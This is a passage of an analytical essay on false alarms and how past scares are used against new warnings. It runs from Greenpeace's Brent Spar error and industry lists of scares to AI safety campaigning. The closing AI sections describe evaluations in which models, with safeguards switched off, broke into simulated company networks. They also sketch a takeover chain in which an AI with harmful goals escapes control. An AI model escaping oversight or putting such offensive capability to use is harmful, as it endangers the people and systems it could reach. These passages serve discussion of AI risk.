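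People also choose which campaigners to support, which could make a false alarm either less or more damaging. A Greenpeace donor who thinks it wrong to dump waste at sea may forgive a bad measurement made in that cause. But an annoyed donor can stop giving at once, while nobody can cancel their payments to the weather service. Opponents of a group already had little trust in it. The people most likely to change their minds after an error are therefore those in between, such as journalists, officials and members of the public with no strong view.

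### Greenpeace and the Brent Spar

The best-known test is Greenpeace's 1995 error over the Brent Spar, a 14,500-tonne floating oil store in the North Sea that Shell no longer needed. Shell planned to sink it in deep water north-west of Scotland, with the British government's approval. Greenpeace activists boarded it on 30 April, and drivers in continental Europe began to boycott Shell's petrol.

During the occupation, activists lowered containers down the vent pipes of the storage tanks to sample their contents. Oily sludge blocked the pipes of two tanks, so they could not sample those. From the other samples, Greenpeace concluded that oil filled the top 60 feet of the 300-foot tanks. On 16 June, according to Hacke (2023), it announced that the Spar held more than 5,500 tonnes of oil. Shell abandoned its plan four days later.

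The containers had probably picked up oil trapped in the pipes. Schoon (1995), in *Greenpeace's Brent Spar apology*, reports that the mistake emerged in Greenpeace's correspondence with Det Norske Veritas, a Norwegian certification company that Shell had hired to make an independent inventory. In early September Peter Melchett, the head of Greenpeace UK, wrote to Shell UK's chairman to apologise. In the letter, quoted in Oil & Gas Journal's *Greenpeace* (1995), Melchett said that Greenpeace had often stressed that its results were not definitive, but that he had given Shell's board a definite quantity on 19 June, and "That was wrong". He did not withdraw Greenpeace's objection to sinking the Spar.

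The inventory came out in October. The Independent's *'Glaring error' on Brent Spar toxic waste* gives its figures, and MarineLink reports what workers found when they later took the Spar apart:

| Source | Oil on board (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Shell's estimate | 53 |
| Greenpeace's estimate | 5,500 |
| Independent inventory | 74–103 |
| Found during dismantling | 150 |

Greenpeace's figure was about 37 times too high, and Shell's was almost three times too low. The inventory also found that Shell might have underestimated the Spar's polychlorinated biphenyls, which are toxic and very persistent chemicals, by a factor of 400. Shell had expected less than 20 grams, but the inspectors thought the light fittings could contain up to eight kilograms.

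The false figure came in the last few days of the winning campaign and made little impact, according to The Independent's *Greenpeace to slash staff and spending*, and until then Greenpeace had relied almost entirely on Shell's own figures for the toxic contents. But Greenpeace made other errors. One of its advertisements accused Shell of dumping "14,500 tonnes of toxic litter", which was the weight of the whole structure. Only about 130 tonnes of it was thought to be troublesome. Pearce's *Greenpeace* (1996) recounts that a year earlier the group had used a photograph of a baby with a grossly enlarged head in an advertisement about nuclear radiation. Britain's advertising regulator found that radiation had not caused the child's condition. Anyone who remembered these cases had good reason to distrust Greenpeace's other numbers as well as the one for oil.

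### What the error cost

Greenpeace kept its victory. In 1995 the OSPAR Commission, through which governments jointly protect the north-east Atlantic, called for a moratorium on dumping offshore installations. It made the ban permanent in 1998, almost three years after the apology, with exceptions for some of the heaviest structures. Shell confirmed after the inventory that it would not propose sea dumping again. It had the Spar cut into rings, which became the base of a quay in Norway.

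The ban may still have been overcautious. Shell said that even ten times the estimated pollution would not have posed a significant threat at that depth, and the marine scientist Anthony Rice argued in *The beached buoy* (Rice, 1996) that Shell had been right, though for the wrong reasons. Two other marine scientists disputed Shell's claim that little lived on the deep-sea floor. Pearce quotes a fourth marine scientist, who sympathized with Greenpeace but complained that the group had not told the public about the risks and costs of the alternatives. Correcting the oil figure did not settle these disputes, and many opponents of dumping thought it wrong in principle, however much oil was on board.

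Greenpeace did not lose large numbers of supporters worldwide after the campaign. Their number had already fallen from 4.8 million in 1990 to 3.1 million at the start of 1995, before the campaign began. It was just over 3 million in 1996, according to The Independent, and almost 2.9 million in 2003, according to Greenpeace (2004). The group announced large cuts in staff and spending within weeks of the apology, but it had been losing income for years and also needed money for new ships. In 1996, sixteen of its founders complained about its decline, which they blamed on a loss of "inspirational initiative".

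Greenpeace lost British supporters in the late 1990s, but its error may not have been the cause. The number fell by 40 percent, from 279,000 in 1995 to 168,000 in 1999, before recovering to 221,000 by 2002, The Independent reported. The conservation group WWF also lost members, although it had made no such error. *The environmental movement in Great Britain* (Rootes 2013) adds that Friends of the Earth, which had a reputation for getting its science right, had fewer supporters in 2000 than in 1990. Over the same years, membership of the Wildlife Trusts, which run nature reserves, almost doubled.

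The decline began years before the Brent Spar, so a loss of interest in campaigning for other reasons seems a likelier explanation than Greenpeace's mistake damaging trust in campaign groups generally and sending donors to quieter organisations. Rootes also writes that Greenpeace had to admit several embarrassing mistakes in its early years in Britain, and its support there still grew rapidly during the 1980s, which counts against a simple cry-wolf effect.

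The polls don't show how far the wider public lost trust. In June 1995, before the apology, The Independent cited MORI polling which found that Britons put 11 times more trust in information from environmental groups than from the government. Squall's *Brent Spar Campaign Vindicated By Public* (1996), an article in an activist magazine, reports a telephone poll of 1,000 people from January 1996, after the apology, but doesn't say who paid for it. In that poll, 57 percent thought the Spar should not have been dumped, while 32 percent were in favour. Among those who knew of the dispute, about 74 percent wanted Greenpeace to keep campaigning against the dumping of oil platforms. These results show that the cause was still popular, but people could have supported it while no longer believing Greenpeace's figures.

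Greenpeace did lose standing with journalists. The energy minister said that the media had been "conned", and some reporters agreed. A Greenpeace writer replied in The Independent's *Brent Spar hangover* that the media had got drunk on the drama and were now blaming the group for the hangover. The oil industry's trade press soon mocked the mistake. The political scientist Grant Jordan, whom Hacke quotes, concluded that Greenpeace had damaged its own image more than Shell's. In DW's *Brent Spar Revisited, 10 Years On* (2005), Karsten Smid, a Greenpeace campaigner in Germany, conceded that the group's credibility had suffered badly. Smid had no reason to exaggerate the damage, which makes his account somewhat more convincing. DW mistakenly says that Greenpeace admitted its error before Shell retreated, which makes the victory look more remarkable than it was. Shell gave in before Greenpeace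 corrected the false figure.

### Owning up

Some people gave Greenpeace credit for the apology. The Independent's *Better to blunder than to lie* called the error stupid and warned that the group's supporters would leave if it kept making such mistakes, but added that governments never admitted theirs. The apology was also prudent, because the inventory was due within weeks and would have exposed the mistake anyway.

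Experiments on scientists suggest that admitting an error is usually better for their reputation than denying it. In *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists* (2015), Fetterman and Sassenberg gave 281 published scientists scenarios in which other researchers repeated an experiment and failed to get the original result. Admitting the mistake harmed the original researcher's reputation less than refusing to admit it. The scientists also overestimated how much a failed replication would hurt someone's reputation.

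Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016) found a similar attitude among 4,786 American adults in *Scientists' Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*. The participants judged scientists more by how they pursued the truth and responded to new evidence than by whether their first result was correct. Both studies used imaginary cases in which participants had nothing at stake, so someone who had boycotted Shell because of a false figure might be less forgiving.

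A source can also correct itself before anyone knows the outcome. Burgeno (2022), in *The Effect of Forecast Inconsistency and Explicit Uncertainty Estimates*, tested how this affects trust, using snow forecasts that people used to decide whether to close schools. Forecasts that changed from one day to the next reduced trust somewhat, but forecasts that turned out to be wrong reduced it more. This is a reason to revise a doubtful claim early, as the physicists who reviewed the RHIC collider did when they withdrew their phrase about a comfortable margin of error.

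Greenpeace apologised and promised reforms. Its international office drafted guidelines that would make a false claim "a sackable offence". The German branch set up a research department and began to require measurements from two independent laboratories before publishing a result. Such rules should prevent some errors, but they may do little to win back lost trust. In *No Replication, No Trust?*, Wingen, Berkessel and Englich (2020) found that people trusted psychology less after learning that many of its findings had failed to replicate. Telling them that psychologists had become more transparent did not measurably restore that trust.

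That result also suggests that repeated errors can damage a whole field, including people who made none. But the damage might spread less easily between environmental groups, because Greenpeace and the Wildlife Trusts have much less in common than psychologists, who share a profession and methods. None of these experiments tested a campaign group, and none included an opponent with a reason to keep reminding people of the mistake.

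## How industries use past scares against new warnings

A company facing a new warning can answer the evidence or remind people of old warnings that failed. To do the latter, someone usually picks a past alarm that the public remembers as false, leaves out whatever was true or disputed in it, adds it to a list of similar cases, and cites the list when the next warning appears.

### Lists of scares

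The best-known list of past scares comes from the American Council on Science and Health. An early version appears in *The Chemical Scare* (1990), a lecture for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The speaker listed the cranberry scare of 1959 and later scares over bacon, hair dye, a red food colouring and electric blankets, and called the Alar scare "the big one".

In 1997 the Council published its own list of 20 scares in a pamphlet, *Facts Versus Fears*. Its compiler, Adam Lieberman, was the Council's director of media and development, according to SourceWatch's *Panic Attack*. The fourth edition, in 2004, listed 27, including a new entry on the false claim that vaccines cause autism.

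In the introduction to its collection of scares, the American Council on Science and Health says it chose ones that had drawn wide attention and had run their course. It left out breast implants because that dispute was not over. Because the collection is limited to unfounded scares, readers see 27 failed warnings and none that proved right. The council also concedes in the introduction that some of the scares exaggerated a small but real risk, though the title describes them all as unfounded.

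Lists like this one shaped the count of 88 supposed overreactions described earlier. By the sources that Hansen and Tickner give for each case, 28 came from the Council's list and 15 from Steven Milloy, who runs a website called JunkScience.com. Adding the books by Wildavsky and Mazur brings the total to 51 of the 88. This is how the Council's and Milloy's cases fared:

| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | From the Council | From Milloy |
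|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 6 | 6 |
| Unsettled | 9 | 7 |
| No government acted | 5 | 1 |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | 3 | 1 |
| Risk-risk trade-off | 3 | 0 |
| Regulatory false positive | 2 | 0 |

The test was strict, and some of the cases that failed it, such as coffee and pancreatic cancer, were false alarms. But Milloy's cases, published in a 2001 book, also included the link between hormone replacement therapy and breast cancer. In 2002, American researchers stopped a large trial of one common form of the therapy, partly because more of the women taking it were developing breast cancer.

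### What the Alar entry leaves out

The American Council on Science and Health's tenth-anniversary article on Alar quotes an EPA official who called NRDC's report misleading. The article does not mention that the EPA put the cancer risk at 45 times its own limit, or that it judged the risk unreasonable in 1992.

The article also reports that 11 of 52 mice on the highest dose of UDMH developed tumours. This is probably an interim figure, and it is far below the complete results, which had been available since 1991. The Council argued, with good reason, that the dose was too high to prove much, but it left out the liver tumours in female rats, which are harder to dismiss.

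### Who paid

The Council began in 1978 with $100,000 from the Sarah Scaife Foundation, which also supported conservative groups. It defended Alar while accepting donations from Uniroyal, Alar's manufacturer, according to the magazine Mother Jones, which obtained some of the Council's internal documents. The Council named its donors at first but reportedly stopped in the early 1990s.

The documents show that corporations and large foundations supplied 58 percent of the Council's donations in the second half of 2012. Coca-Cola gave $50,000, and the pesticide makers Bayer CropScience and Syngenta gave $30,000 and $22,500. Staff also planned to approach companies about particular disputes, such as a Californian vote on labelling GM food. The Council's founder, Elizabeth Whelan, called it "the great defender of petrochemical companies" in a 1992 memo.

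The Council's director replied that donors had no influence on its conclusions. Its decades of campaigning against cigarettes give his claim some support. By 2012, however, it was promoting electronic cigarettes as a safer alternative and expected $338,200 from tobacco companies within a year. The Council's staff could sincerely believe a conclusion and still be paid to repeat it. The funding is a reason to check each of the Council's entries, though several turn out to be correct.

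### From apples to secondhand smoke

In January 1993 the EPA classified secondhand smoke as a human carcinogen. *Bad Science* (1993), a ring-binder of arguments against that decision, survives as a draft dated 26 March in an archive of tobacco industry documents. It consists of short messages, each followed by supporting quotations and newspaper cuttings.

The messages introduce tobacco smoke as one of six subjects before they turn to the EPA's report on it. The second message claims that scientists have criticised government studies of asbestos, pesticides, dioxin, radon, tobacco smoke and water. The fifth is the first to discuss the EPA's report, and it opens with the words "Like many studies before it". One of the cuttings, a *Chicago Tribune* column that mentions Alar, is about pesticide law, not tobacco.

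Some of the complaints were sound. Another item in the binder describes a court case in which a federal judge found that the EPA had tested a hospital disinfectant badly. But the agency's poor laboratory work had little bearing on the evidence about secondhand smoke, which came largely from studies of non-smokers married to smokers.

Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, wanted other industries to join the campaign to make its own part less visible. It hired public relations firms to help set up The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition, which was meant to look like a grassroots group of scientists and policymakers, according to UCSF's *Internal documents reveal tobacco industry strategy undermine unwelcome research* (2001). A high enough standard of proof would protect any product, and *Beyond nutrition and physical activity* describes how the companies also hoped to change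 what counted as proof.

Milloy started his website in about 1996 and became the coalition's president in March 1997, according to *Junkman climbs to the top*. That September he asked another cigarette company, Brown & Williamson, for $50,000, in a letter quoted by Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors the press. In 1998 the magazine Reason recommended the Council's list and Milloy's site together to readers who felt "spooked by environmental scaremongers". Those readers could not easily have known that a cigarette company had helped create the coalition Milloy ran.

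### Alar as a byword

By the mid-1990s journalists were using Alar as shorthand for a false alarm. Elliot Negin, writing in the *Columbia Journalism Review* in 1996, searched a database of recent coverage and found about 80 pieces that discussed whether Alar had been dangerous. All but a handful treated the scare as unfounded. Negin himself called Alar "a potent carcinogen", but the Council cites his count as a sign that the environmentalists' case had lost credibility. The count measures only what journalists believed. In 1998 Jane Brody of *The New York Times* put Alar first in a column on unwarranted scares. A coalition of environmental groups paid $23,800 for an advertisement in the same newspaper to disagree.

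The comparison soon spread to other products. In November 1998 Greenpeace reported that soft vinyl toys contained up to 41 percent phthalates, chemicals that soften plastic and that children might swallow when chewing the toys. The Council treated the report as one more scare, according to PR Watch's *The Junkyard Dogs of Science* (1998). Congress restricted several phthalates in toys in 2008. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, used the Council's 2004 edition in an article that recalled the Alar "fiasco" and listed dioxin among wrongly demonised substances. The International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified the most toxic dioxin as a human carcinogen in 1997.

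The Environmental Working Group responded with its own account of the Alar episode in February 1999. Wiles and colleagues complained that people who called Alar a baseless scare rarely said how the episode ended. They also used the precedent to support their own case, arguing that officials always call food safe until they ban something in it. Foundations including the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Turner Foundation paid for the report.

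The new warning was about organophosphates, insecticides that attack the nervous system. Wiles and colleagues calculated that 610,000 American children aged one to five ate more than the official safe dose every day, over half of them because of one chemical, methyl parathion. The figure sounds worse than it is, because regulators set safe doses well below the level known to do harm. But that August the EPA ended the use of methyl parathion on apples, peaches and many other foods that children eat. The regulator thus largely accepted a warning that people might have dismissed because of Alar.

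### Why the apple growers lost in court

In November 1990 eleven apple growers sued CBS, NRDC and NRDC's public relations firm on behalf of about 4,700 growers in Washington State. They sued for product disparagement, which is similar to libel but protects the reputation of goods instead of a person. The growers had to prove that CBS had made a false statement, knew it was false and intended to hurt their business. The trial court dismissed the claims against NRDC and its firm, and in 1993 it ruled for CBS without a trial.

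The Ninth Circuit appeal judges agreed two years later in *Auvil v. CBS 60 Minutes* (1995). The growers' only challenge to the science was that nobody had studied whether Alar causes cancer in people. The judges replied that scientists routinely use animal tests to assess human risks, so the absence of human studies did not make the broadcast false.

They also wanted a jury to consider the programme's overall message, which in their view was that studies had conclusively shown that apples cause cancer in humans. A claim that studies are conclusive is much easier to disprove than the studies themselves. The court refused to look beyond the individual statements. Broadcasters could not predict what message a jury might find in a programme, and the judges feared that this uncertainty would discourage reporting.

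The court decided only that the growers had not produced enough evidence that CBS's claims were false, but Wiles and colleagues treat the result as proof that CBS was right about the science. With a better-prepared case, the growers might have attacked the opening claim that Alar was the "most potent" carcinogen in the food supply, since aflatoxin is far more potent. Even then, they would have had to show that CBS knew the claim was false.

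The lawsuit cost about $1 million in legal fees, according to The Spokesman-Review, a Washington State newspaper. CBS could afford to defend itself, but a small campaign group might have gone bankrupt even if it won.

### Food-disparagement laws

While the growers' case was in the courts, farm and pesticide lobbyists persuaded state legislatures to make such suits easier to win. One of the new laws defined false information as information "not based on reliable scientific facts or data", according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. That definition makes early warnings legally risky, because a critic who accurately reports a first worrying study may still lack the data to satisfy a court.

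By the usual count, 13 states have food-disparagement laws: Alabama, Arizona, Colorado, Florida, Georgia, Idaho, Louisiana, Mississippi, North Dakota, Ohio, Oklahoma, South Dakota and Texas.

Texas cattlemen sued the television host Oprah Winfrey under their state's food disparagement law. In April 1996 a guest on her show, the former rancher Howard Lyman, warned that American farmers were feeding the remains of cattle to other cattle, the practice that had spread mad cow disease in Britain. He also agreed that the disease could make AIDS look like the common cold. Winfrey said this had stopped her cold from eating another burger, and cattle prices fell.

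The trial judge ruled that the food-disparagement law did not apply, which left the cattlemen with an ordinary disparagement claim. A jury in Amarillo, in cattle country, rejected that claim in February 1998, and an appeals court upheld the result in 2000. Lyman's comparison with AIDS greatly exaggerated the danger, and the United States has since found only a handful of infected cattle. His complaint about feed was sound enough that federal regulators had banned most of what he objected to before the trial began.

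Another company, Beef Products Inc., had more success after it sued ABC News in 2012 over reports on its processed beef trimmings, which critics called "pink slime". Food Safety News' *Alar case is precedent for BPI v. ABC* (2012) described the apple growers' case as the most important precedent, because it required proof of falsehood. But the company could also use South Dakota's law, which allows triple damages. ABC settled during the trial in 2017, and its owner, Disney, reported a $177 million litigation charge that quarter. The settlement left open whether the reports were false.

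### Does the tactic work?

Magazines and think tanks repeated the lists, and newspapers adopted their account of Alar, but it is much harder to show that the lists changed a decision. The Council wrote in 2004 that the public had reacted less strongly to scares since Alar, and suggested that growing scepticism might be one reason. It acknowledged that people may also have grown tired of health warnings.

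Some experimental evidence suggests that attacking a source can make people doubt its claims. The psychologist Ralph Barnes and colleagues found in 2018 that telling people about a scientist's conflict of interest could reduce their belief in a claim about as much as criticising the research behind it. The experiment did not test lists of old scares. It also suggests that critics can benefit from the same effect when they expose an industry's funding.

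Secondhand smoke is the best candidate for a case in which this tactic helped delay action on a sound warning. The federal workplace safety agency proposed restricting smoking in workplaces nationwide in 1994 and dropped the plan in 2001. But tobacco companies also lobbied, sued and flooded the agency with comments, and nobody has separated the effect of their "bad science" campaign from that of these other efforts.

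Some of this influence may be impossible to detect. Hansen and Tickner cite an argument that agencies hesitate to acknowledge a hazard partly because they expect the industry to accuse them of creating hysteria. A well-known list of scares makes that accusation easier to believe, and if an official keeps quiet for that reason, there is no delayed rule for researchers to find.

### When an old error is fair evidence

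Past mistakes are relevant when they help to predict the next one. In the earlier example of a listener who doesn't know how careful a source is, three false alarms in a row reduced the chance that the source's next warning was true from 30 percent to 16 percent.

New evidence can still outweigh the record. Suppose the source produces a study whose result is ten times as likely if the hazard is real as if it is not. The odds that the warning is true go from 16:84 to 160:84, which is a 66 percent chance. With a clean record, the same study would have raised the chance from 30 to 81 percent, so the old errors still count, but much less than the study does. If someone else raised the three false alarms, the listener has little reason to start below 30 percent.

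*Cancer Scares And Our Inverted Health Priorities* (Imprimis, 1991) also makes a fair argument about priorities, urging Americans to stop "squishing the public health ants" and attack the elephants. Smoking did kill far more people than Alar could have. That is a good reason to spend more effort on smoking, but it doesn't show that a particular small risk is imaginary or expensive to remove.

Critics can misuse precedent too, and their favourite precedent is tobacco. Wiles and colleagues compared pesticide makers to the tobacco industry for demanding absolute proof of harm. The comparison is fair where a company has secretly paid people to raise doubts, but it can silence people whose doubts are honest. Phillips (2007), in *Warning*, describes asking for articles about political threats to epidemiology and receiving none about industry or government. All the submissions were accusations that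 anti-smoking activists were attacking legitimate scientists.

The journal published two of them, one by James Enstrom and one by Michael Siegel. Enstrom had taken tobacco industry money for research on secondhand smoke, which was a good reason to examine his work closely. Siegel supported smoking bans but thought some campaigners had exaggerated the danger of brief exposure to healthy people. Comparing him to a tobacco lobbyist would have been unfair and would not have answered his point.

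A few questions help to tell fair uses of an old error from unfair ones, whichever side cites it:

- Did the same people make the error, or use the same method? NRDC's use of rejected mouse studies is a good reason to check the data behind its next risk estimate, but no reason to doubt Greenpeace's measurements of toys.
- Does the account include what the critics got right? An honest entry on Alar would give both NRDC's inflated figure and the EPA's own finding that the risk was too high.
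- Who chose the cases, and when? The Council picked its 27 scares knowing how they had turned out, which makes them weaker evidence than the older collection that Mazur used.
- Does the speaker go on to address the new evidence? The binder on tobacco smoke did criticise the EPA's statistics, and those criticisms deserved an answer. The cuttings about pesticides did not bear on them.
- Would the speaker accept the same rule for the other side? If one false alarm discredits every later campaigner, the industry's long defence of leaded petrol should discredit every later company.

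## What these errors warn people who campaign for AI safety

People on both sides of the argument over artificial intelligence (AI) cite the campaigns against reactors and GM crops. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that the precautionary principle had been invented to stop nuclear power, "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in my lifetime", and that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". His history is doubtful, since Sweden was already applying the principle to chemicals in 1973. But closing reactors did cause deaths in Germany, and people who want to slow AI should be able to explain why doing so would not cause deaths too.

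Some campaigners study the same movements to learn how to win. In *Go Mobilize?*, Harrison (2023) used the European campaign against GM crops as a model to explore whether protests could bring about an American pause in AI development. Harrison, who had taken part in AI protests, surveyed six historians and found that small protests had won a lot of news coverage. Opposition also rose quickly after events with no logical connection to GM food, such as the mad cow crisis and the cloning of Dolly the sheep. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition grew from 33 to 51 percent in Britain and from 46 to 65 percent in France. Harrison advised AI protesters to emphasise injustice, because "intellectualizing about future risks does not mobilize the public".

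Harrison set aside whether a pause would be a good idea, and thought worries about AI were more legitimate than worries about GM crops. It is reasonable to study tactics separately from goals, but a campaign's success is not evidence that it is right. European campaigners won restrictions on GM crops that the evidence on food safety did not support, and fear of an unrelated cattle disease would help a mistaken campaign as readily as a sound one.

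The comparison may also be a poor guide to tactics. A commenter on *Efficacy of AI Activism*, a forum post about earlier attempts to restrain technology, pointed out that AI companies could spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying and that governments see AI as vital to national competitiveness.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) say that some of the AI industry's strongest critics share its belief that AI's capabilities will determine what happens to society, and so concentrate on slowing those capabilities. The three researchers expect people and organisations to change more slowly than the technology. They accept that slowing down can provide valuable time, but object when keeping things as they are becomes the goal, as in resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They would put more effort into making society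 resilient to AI's harms.

### Warnings old enough to judge

Many AI warnings concern systems that nobody has built yet. A few older warnings are specific enough to check, although several came from AI companies rather than outside critics.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote fairly convincing paragraphs of text. It withheld the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", which it said could include fake news, impersonation, abuse and spam. It published a small version at once and larger ones over the following months. Two students at Brown University built their own copy that August. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

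OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was wrong about that model, though people have since misused later models in every way OpenAI listed. Headlines called GPT-2 too dangerous to release, but OpenAI was less certain, writing of its decision to withhold the full model that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". The nine-month delay did little harm, so it is hard to call it overcautious.

The best-known call for a pause came in March 2023, in an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. It asked all laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. No leading laboratory did so. The letter also asked whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization", but it didn't say how likely that was or when it might happen, so six months without a disaster didn't prove it wrong.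 Its one checkable claim, that AI was "becoming human-competitive at general tasks", has held up well. Its warning about loss of control can't yet be counted as either a false alarm or a sound warning.

Claims about biological weapons were more specific. In June 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reported that chatbots had helped students identify possible pandemic viruses and ways to obtain them. They concluded that such models would make these agents widely accessible, "even to people with little or no laboratory training". But they had not compared the students with a group using only the internet. The RAND Corporation included such a group in its own exercise and reported in January 2024 that chatbots made no significant difference to the quality of attack plans. For the models of the time, the MIT conclusion went well beyond its evidence.

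Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, told a Senate committee in July 2023 that extrapolating to the systems expected in two to three years suggested "a substantial risk" that AI would enable "many more actors" to carry out large biological attacks. RAND tested the models available when he spoke, so its result does not refute him. In May 2025 Anthropic put stronger safeguards on a new model because it could no longer rule out that the model would give novices meaningful help. That supports his warning only in part, because the company acted on its own doubts and no large attack is known to have followed.

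### A warning about hacking that held up

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published in February 2018 by researchers from universities, OpenAI and campaign groups, warned that "the costs of attacks may be lowered" by AI systems doing work that normally takes skilled people. Evidence for this was thin for years. In early 2024 OpenAI said GPT-4 offered attackers "only limited, incremental capabilities", and anyone judging the warning then might have called it a false alarm.

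The evidence is much stronger now. In April 2026 a model called Claude Mythos Preview became the first to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, according to the British government's AI Security Institute, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results for three OpenAI models:

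| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute's chief executive said his team had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

These figures bear out the warning that AI would make skilled attacks cheap, but they don't measure how much damage criminals will do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Someone using the released version would face obstacles that were absent from the test.

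### Forecasts that moved in both directions

Some people who warn about AI make forecasts precise enough to be proved wrong. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI takes over all programming and then becomes superintelligent, both within 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year, and that their median dates (equally likely to be too early or too late) were somewhat later.

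The group, now called the AI Futures Project, has since moved its dates both later and earlier:

| Date | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI does all programming | Early 2027 in the scenario |
| About January 2026 | A company would sooner lose its programmers than its AI | Medians of late 2029 (Kokotajlo) and early 2032 (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | The same | Medians of mid-2028 and mid-2030 |
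| November 2026 | AI does research better than a team of the best people | Likely in 2027, according to every author |

The middle two rows come from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) assessed the group's own scenario and found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the figure to roughly 75 percent in July.

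The sharp change in November followed an estimate from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR thought Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Splitting the doubling on a logarithmic scale gives the same answer:

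2^0.8 ≈ 1.7

METR said it would not be surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3, which by the same calculation puts AI's contribution anywhere from 1.2 to 2.4. The new dates therefore depend heavily on an uncertain number. They also reveal an earlier mistake, since less than three months before, even the group's most aggressive model had implied a chance of under 4 percent that the speed-up would reach 1.7 or more by November.

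The more common error lately has been to expect too little progress in AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that expert forecasters, AI researchers and the public had all expected slower progress than occurred. The leaders of AI companies had mostly expected slightly faster progress than occurred. This is a good reason to take warnings about speed seriously, but a correct forecast of when a powerful system will arrive doesn't show that the system will be dangerous.

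### "Hoax" and "regulatory capture"

Whatever their record, campaigners face opponents who say they are exaggerating. In September 2026 President Donald Trump wrote that AI "destroying Humanity, and all other things bad, is a HOAX" and blamed a "SICK conspiracy", according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls AI risks a ‘hoax,’ claims ‘conspiracy’ against AI, data centers* (2026). RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) reports that he compared the fears to warnings about climate change.

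This is the old tactic of answering a new warning by citing a past one, but the precedent is a poor choice because the evidence for climate change is strong.

Amodei had proposed compulsory risk assessments, independent audits, government power to block training or releases, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build the next. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, made the more serious charge that this plan was "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself (AIAIAI.FYI, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*, 2026, summarising reporting by Axios). In September he had also asked why the companies needed Washington's permission to slow down (Bolt, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, 2026).

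Supporters of regulation answer that no company can safely stop alone. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) take the companies at their word and write that the builders "don't trust themselves, or each other" in an unregulated race. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quotes this passage and adds that the companies may simply want to keep out competitors.

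Both explanations could be true. Audits cost a small company proportionally more than a large one, just as strict GM rules were a heavy burden on the public institutes behind Golden Rice. But the waiting period would slow the leading companies most, because they have the models most useful for building the next ones. Sacks's question is also reasonable, since a company that describes a grave danger while continuing to create it gives people a reason to doubt its sincerity. Harrison had urged protesters to make the same accusation of hypocrisy, but neither hypocrisy nor commercial self-interest shows whether the danger is real.

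In earlier disputes, industries generally denied the hazard and outsiders warned of it. In AI, some of the most prominent warnings come from the industry itself, so campaigners who rely on them can repeat claims shaped by its conflicts of interest. Campaigners need evidence that people can check without trusting a company.

### Showing how a number was made

NRDC and the EPA published the inputs to their estimates of the risk from Alar, so other people could trace nearly all of the difference between the estimates to the choice of mouse studies. People can't check an AI slogan that Harrison quotes, "10% chance of extinction is too high", in the same way, because it doesn't include the inputs behind the figure. Almost anyone who believed the figure would agree with the slogan, so the argument is about where the 10 percent comes from.

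Campaigners who estimate the chance that AI will kill everyone could break the estimate into steps. For example, they might estimate the chance that someone builds a system able to overpower humanity, that it has harmful goals, that it escapes control, that people fail to stop it, and that everyone dies as a result. If each step has a 60 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the total is 0.6⁵, or about 8 percent. At 80 percent each, it is about 33 percent.

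Some safety researchers would object that nobody has data for these steps, so the result only looks scientific. Long chains can also mislead, because people forget that a danger that gets past the early steps is more likely to get past the later ones, and because they leave out other routes to disaster. These are good reasons to give a range and say which inputs are guesses. They aren't reasons to prefer a bare 10 percent, because it has the same weaknesses and readers can't see them.

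Campaigners should also say in advance what would change their minds. The AI Futures Project could grade its own predictions because they had dates, whereas the pause letter contained almost nothing that readers could check. Extinction can't serve as a test, and if a system concealed its aims, it might appear safe until it was too late, so years of safe operation would prove little, as with the colliders. But evidence could disprove many of the claims on which the extinction warning depends. For instance, if novices with the best models did no better at laboratory work than novices with a search engine, the biological warning would lose much of its support. If no observation could lower a campaigner's estimate, the campaigner should say that it rests on theory alone.

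### What a year's delay would cost

Opponents of nuclear reactors seldom counted the harm from the energy sources that would be used instead. The equivalent mistake for AI safety campaigners would be to assume that delaying AI does no harm.

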